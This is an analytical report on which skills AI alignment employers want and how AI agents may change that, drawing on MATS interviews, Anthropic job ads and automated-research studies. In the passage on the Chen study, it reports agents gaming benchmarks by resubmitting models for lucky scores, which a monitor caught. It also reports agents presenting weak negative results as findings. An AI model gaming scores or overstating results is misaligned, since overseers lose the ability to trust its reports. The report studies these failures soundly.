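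## The skill mixes employers want, and the effect of AI agents

Many other organisations share Resolution's reluctance to hire people who need a lot of mentoring. MATS, a training programme that places new alignment researchers with experienced mentors, interviewed employers and funders about their needs in 2024 and again in late 2025. The results are impressions, not counts of vacancies or hires, but they give a rough idea of which skills employers value most.

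### Iterators, Connectors and Amplifiers

For the 2024 study, yams, Jones and colleagues held 31 interviews and described three types of researcher. Iterators run experiments quickly within an existing agenda and use each result to choose the next one. Connectors link theory to experiment and create new agendas. They can usually run experiments too, but base them on their own theories. Amplifiers understand research well enough to do some of it, but are most useful as managers and communicators. The study gives Neel Nanda as an example of an Iterator and Paul Christiano as an example of a Connector, and notes that experienced researchers are often hard to classify.

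Different kinds of organisation had different priorities in 2024:

| Kind of organisation | Wanted most | Wanted next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at large AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Small technical organisations (under 10 staff) | Iterators | Machine learning engineers |
| Growing technical organisations (10 to 30 staff) | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

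The large companies had long lists of experiments and too few people to run them. Most small organisations existed to pursue one Connector's ideas and had little need for a second. These organisations began to need managers as they approached 20 staff. Academics also wanted Iterators most, but valued Connectors more than the companies did.

Employers often hired Amplifiers who knew little about AI safety, because people can learn management in other fields. Iterators from outside the field could need six months or more of retraining. Connectors were almost impossible to find outside the field, according to yams and colleagues, because people learn to reason about AI safety mainly by doing a lot of it in conversation with others who do the same.

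By this account, management is the most portable of the three strengths and the ability to create agendas is the least. But moving between two alignment agendas should be easier than entering the field, since a Connector who changes agenda has already done much of the reasoning required. Christiano, for example, has worked on both debate and heuristic arguments. A Connector also needs an employer who believes in their ideas, so a Connector whose agenda has just failed may have few potential employers, even if they reason as well as before.

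MATS has a stake in these findings because it trains people for such jobs and most of its own staff are Amplifiers. Its co-director Ryan Kidd, who says he is partly an Amplifier himself, told the podcast Into AI Safety that finding more Amplifiers was the easiest opportunity the field was missing.

### Hiring without time to mentor

The second study, from the last quarter of 2025, consists of 23 interviews, a few of them about policy jobs. MATS found that technical organisations lacked senior researchers who could supervise others. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few people well, so employers look for candidates who can work independently from the start.

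A researcher who changes agendas, such as an SAE specialist moving to debate, will still need some guidance in the first months. An employer with nobody free to give it may prefer a less talented person who already knows the work.

Employers also told MATS that they relied most on their own experience of working with a candidate, or on a recommendation from a colleague they trusted. Ordinary academic references counted for little, because professors tend to praise all their students. A researcher whose former colleagues are known across the field can therefore take a good reputation into a new agenda, while an equally skilled researcher who has worked only in a small, isolated group may have nobody to vouch for them.

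A trial period is one way around this. In *Researcher (expression of interest)*, ARC offers visits of one to three months and expects to invite a third to a half of visitors to stay. It expects to offer permanent jobs without a visit only to people with a clear research record. A theorist from another agenda could use such a visit to show their ability. However, some employers told MATS that three months was often too short to tell whether someone was independent or only did well under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials so that they could assess more people.

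MATS also found that the leading AI companies separate safety research from production. Researchers test new ideas, and production engineers build the successful ones into the companies' systems. The engineers might have to make a model less harmful without making it worse at coding or following instructions. People can't learn this work outside these companies, so the companies mostly fill the jobs with engineers they already employ. When a research agenda closes, production work is therefore a much more realistic option for researchers who are already at one of these companies.

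The separation isn't complete, since OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment Oversight* advertises a job on a team that both studies how people could supervise AI systems much more intelligent than they are and builds oversight tools already in use.

Employers still advertise for all three types, sometimes in combination. *Research Lead* (2026), from the non-profit FAR.AI, is for someone who can create an agenda and lead a team but will also write code, which combines a Connector's work with an Iterator's. Anthropic has advertised an Amplifier's job, for a manager to coach researchers and recruit more of them while keeping a deep understanding of the team's technical work. On its *Redwood Research* page, MATS asks for "fast empirical iterators and strategists" to work on AI control.

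### Comparing skill mixes

Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Interpretability* job mainly involves building software that lets researchers record and edit a model's activations. It requires no research experience. In the job advertisement, Anthropic tells applicants that training dictionary learning models, the family that includes SAEs, "looks a lot like model pretraining", the first and largest stage of training a language model. This supports the view that much of the skill of training SAEs is general engineering, at least for the employer with the most interpretability staff.

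Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* is more about running experiments. It covers scalable oversight, control and several other subjects, and one sample project is to test debate using reinforcement learning. Anthropic evidently thinks the same skills suit all of these subjects, so a researcher there could move from debate to control without a different skill mix.

The table scores each skill 2 if Anthropic lists it as a responsibility or main qualification, 1 if it appears only as a desirable extra or in a sample project, and 0 if it doesn't appear. The scores in the last column, for a job in theoretical alignment, are assumptions and don't come from an advertisement.

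| Skill | Interpretability | Alignment Science | Theory (assumed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Large-scale computing | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Work on model internals | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Language models | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Empirical research | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Writing papers | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Knowledge of AI safety | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Setting priorities | 2 | 0 | 2 |
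| Working with others | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Mathematical proof | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The cosine that Hill and colleagues used to compare citations can also compare these columns. It is 1 if two jobs use the same skills in the same proportions and 0 if they have none in common. For the two Anthropic jobs,

similarity = 13 / √(22 × 20) ≈ 0.62

where 13 comes from multiplying the two scores for each skill and adding the results, and 22 and 20 are the sums of each column's squared scores. For interpretability and theory,

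similarity = 4 / √(22 × 16) ≈ 0.21

The exact numbers depend on the scoring. If every skill that appears counts as 1, the similarities are 0.67 and 0.19, so the two experimental jobs are still much closer to each other than interpretability is to theory.

This is only an illustration, because two advertisements from one company are a very small sample and the table includes no training curricula or jobs in evaluations. The Alignment Science advertisement also refers to Claude 4, a model from 2025, so Anthropic may since have changed what it looks for.

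Research taste is almost absent from the table. Employers told MATS that it was perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to develop, yet only the interpretability advertisement mentions anything like it, the ability to prioritise the most important work. This is probably because applicants can't easily prove they have taste, which would also explain why employers rely so much on people who have worked with the applicant.

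Having the right skills for an agenda helps only if there are jobs to apply for. If one in five of the jobs counted in September 2025 became vacant each year (an invented rate), there would be about 24 vacancies in interpretability, 20 in evaluations, 2 in control and fewer than 2 in agent foundations. The figure for control is probably too low, because Anthropic hires for control as part of a broader job. Theorists have few vacancies in their own agenda, and their skills are a poor match for most of the others.

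### Signs that the weights are changing

Employers expect AI agents to change which skills they need. Some teams at leading companies told MATS that their way of working had "completely changed" in three years, and that they were starting to let agents build entire features. Senior engineers got much more out of the agents than junior ones, because they noticed and corrected badly designed code. Junior engineers often accepted what the agent wrote, and someone had to rewrite it later.

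The organisations expected that within two to five years they would need fewer junior people to carry out technical work, and more people with research taste, strategic judgement and the ability to direct AI systems and check their output. Most of the technical organisations also expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as agents took over the daily work of Iterators. In 2024, interviewees had disagreed about their future needs. When a reader asked how well the 2024 findings had held up, MATS replied that it had not formally checked, but thought they had been broadly right.

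Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. A typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since more code isn't necessarily better code. In a March 2026 survey of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that they produced four times as much with Claude as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks this estimate was somewhat too high.

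These are Anthropic's figures about its own product, and they don't show that the company now wants less programming skill. Staff still direct Claude and review the code it writes, and the engineers who are best at recognising wrong code learned by writing code themselves.

Employers can also change which skills they value most for reasons unrelated to agents. In an older advertisement, also called *Research Engineer, Interpretability*, Anthropic asked applicants to design experiments and develop ways to reverse-engineer language models. Another earlier version still put running and analysing experiments first. The current one puts infrastructure first, because engineering has become a bottleneck as the research has matured. Engineering skill therefore became more important in this job while agents were getting better at writing code. Anthropic may also have moved the experimental work to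 a job with a different title, in which case its needs changed less than the advertisements suggest.

### Automated research on measurable problems

Agents can also do part of the research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.8 agents to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in smaller language models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong). Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, tested them and shared the results. Each attempt could use about half an hour of training on one processor.

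The agents had three to five benchmarks for each problem. The score on each was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share closed = (score − original score) / (1 − original score)

To get an overall score, the researchers multiplied the shares for n benchmarks and took the nth root. A method that closed 50% of the gap on two benchmarks and 8% on a third would score

(0.5 × 0.5 × 0.08)^(1/3) ≈ 0.27

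and a method that achieved nothing on one of them would score zero. This made it harder for an agent to succeed by improving a model on just one test. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 people each spent up to eight hours developing ideas. They had an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, and all had published on at least one of the ten problems. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the problems. On each of the seven, the best automated method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%.

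Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. People submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents could try about 150 methods and keep the best. A specialist who could run 150 experiments would presumably improve on their first idea too. Choosing the highest of so many noisy scores also makes the winning method look better than it is.

In a second comparison, the agents did about equally well whether they started from one of the human ideas (30 runs) or chose their own direction (another 30). So on these problems, a specialist's advice about where to start added little, even though choosing a direction is part of research taste. But all the agents had read a survey of published research, so even those without a human idea were using what specialists had learned.

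In single test runs on sycophancy, leaving out the survey lowered the overall score from 29.4% to 20.7%. Preventing the agents from reading one another's results lowered it from 23.3% to 17.1%. These differences could be partly due to chance, but they suggest that knowing what others have tried is as useful to agents as to people. The agents recorded every result, including the failures that human researchers seldom publish, so each could learn from the others' mistakes within hours. If research groups did the same, newcomers could learn some of what only specialists now know.

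The agents also needed checking. A second model found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance. None of the methods that the researchers reported as successes came from cheating, but they warn that an agent that did more to avoid detection might do more damage.

All of this concerns failures that researchers already know how to measure. Chen and colleagues first published the work as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and the later title makes a more limited claim. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* describes what could go wrong when work has no clear score. Even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone, agents could produce convincing research with serious mistakes that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers would then wrongly believe that their next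 model was safe. Employers will need more people who can find these mistakes as agents produce more of this research.

### Agents on open-ended questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on questions with no score to improve. They took the main question from each of two unpublished conference papers and asked the researchers who wrote the papers to grade the agents' answers. One question, from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about how to detect when a model that analyses tables is receiving data unlike what it was built for. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, with $3,000 of model usage and additional computing power for experiments.

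The agents reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired their own computing environment, though the researchers had to fix one software fault. Nine of the 11 colleagues who made predictions had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. But the original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a six-point scale.

The agents' research taste was uneven. Their first ideas resembled the original authors' own, but the agents scoped their tests poorly, using small or hand-picked datasets. They also dropped ideas at the wrong times. In the study of personas, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. In the other study, the agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and then argued that no solution existed, although it had more than 100 hours left.

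AI reviewers pointed out many of the same faults as the human experts. The agents responded mostly by adding qualifications and making narrower claims, without starting again. They also gave serious and minor criticisms about equal weight. A good supervisor would have told them which criticism undermined the whole paper.

Much of the missing judgement was not specific to either subject. If a few small tests had failed, an experienced researcher from almost any experimental agenda would hesitate to conclude that no method can work. But the authors also complained that one paper added little to particular earlier studies, and recognising that takes knowledge of the subject. The reviews suggest that agents lack both kinds of judgement, but don't show which would have helped more.

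The evidence comes from only two papers, and the graders knew that AI had written them. The agents also had to produce a paper and couldn't report failure instead, which may have encouraged them to present weak negative results as findings. A repeat of the second study with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems, so the result doesn't depend on one model. Some of the study's lead researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. They disclose this and have released most of their records so that others can check their interpretation.

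Anthropic is more optimistic that AI can acquire this judgement. It collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unproductive direction, and asked several models what they would have done next. Another Claude model, given the outcome of the work, preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. This suggests that newer models are getting better at such decisions, and that judgement may not stay scarce. It doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic selected moments when people had chosen badly.

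### Easier moves or scarcer judgement

Agents could help researchers change agendas by making specialised techniques easier to use. A debate researcher who joined an interpretability team would no longer need months to learn how to train a sparse autoencoder, because an agent could do it. But agents can also do ordinary programming, the skill that most clearly carries over between agendas. If employers no longer need people for that, researchers who change agendas will have less to offer, and will depend more on judgement that may be tied to their old subject.

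The scores for the two Anthropic jobs show how these effects could work against each other. Suppose agents do certain tasks so well that employers stop looking for those skills:

| Skills that employers stop looking for | Similarity of the two jobs |
|---|---|
| None | 0.62 |
| Work on model internals, reinforcement learning | 0.70 |
| Software engineering, large-scale computing | 0.48 |
| All four | 0.59 |

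The jobs become more alike when agents take over the specialised techniques. Taking over general engineering has the opposite effect, and if agents do both, the jobs stay about as similar as before. The interpretability job would change most, because three of its main skills would no longer count.

The proportion of time that agents save someone who changes agendas also depends on whether the researcher's judgement carries over. Suppose, for illustration, that a researcher needs six months to learn a new agenda's techniques, and agents reduce this to one. If their judgement carries over completely, they become productive after one month instead of six. If they also need a year to acquire judgement about the new subject, they become productive after 13 months instead of 18. Agents save five months in both cases, all of it on learning techniques. As techniques get easier to learn, acquiring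 judgement will make up most of the remaining difficulty of changing agendas.

The evidence so far gives some reason to expect that agents will make it easier for experienced experimenters to move between agendas. Agents can already do much of the engineering these researchers would otherwise have to learn, and the researchers know how to avoid many of the mistakes Kirgis and colleagues found. The evidence is weaker for theorists, since neither Chen nor Kirgis and their colleagues tested work like agent foundations.

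The prospects are worse for junior researchers. Employers expect to hire fewer of them for the technical work that agents can do, and many people develop taste through that work. Agents could let junior researchers run more experiments in the same time, which would give them more chances to predict results and check their predictions. But someone who lets an agent choose the experiment and interpret the result may not learn much.

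Anecdotes suggest that relying on agents can weaken understanding. The junior engineers accepted bad code, and an Anthropic employee said that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". None of the studies above tests whether people learn an unfamiliar agenda faster or less thoroughly with an agent's help.

A randomised trial could test this. Experienced researchers from another agenda would spend several weeks on an unfamiliar problem, half with agents and half without. At the end, everyone would explain their results, find errors planted in a new piece of research and plan a further experiment, all without AI. If the people with agents had produced more but did worse on this final test, the agents would have helped them do the work but not learn to judge it.

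Researchers could test whether judgement is tied to a subject by adapting the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues. They would give the same agents to specialists in the subject, equally experienced people from other agendas, and beginners, then have experts grade the resulting papers without knowing who directed the work. If the outsiders did nearly as well as the specialists, and much better than the beginners, most of the judgement that agents lack would carry over between agendas. If they did no better than the beginners, that judgement would be tied to the subject, and easier access to technical skill would do little to help people change agendas.
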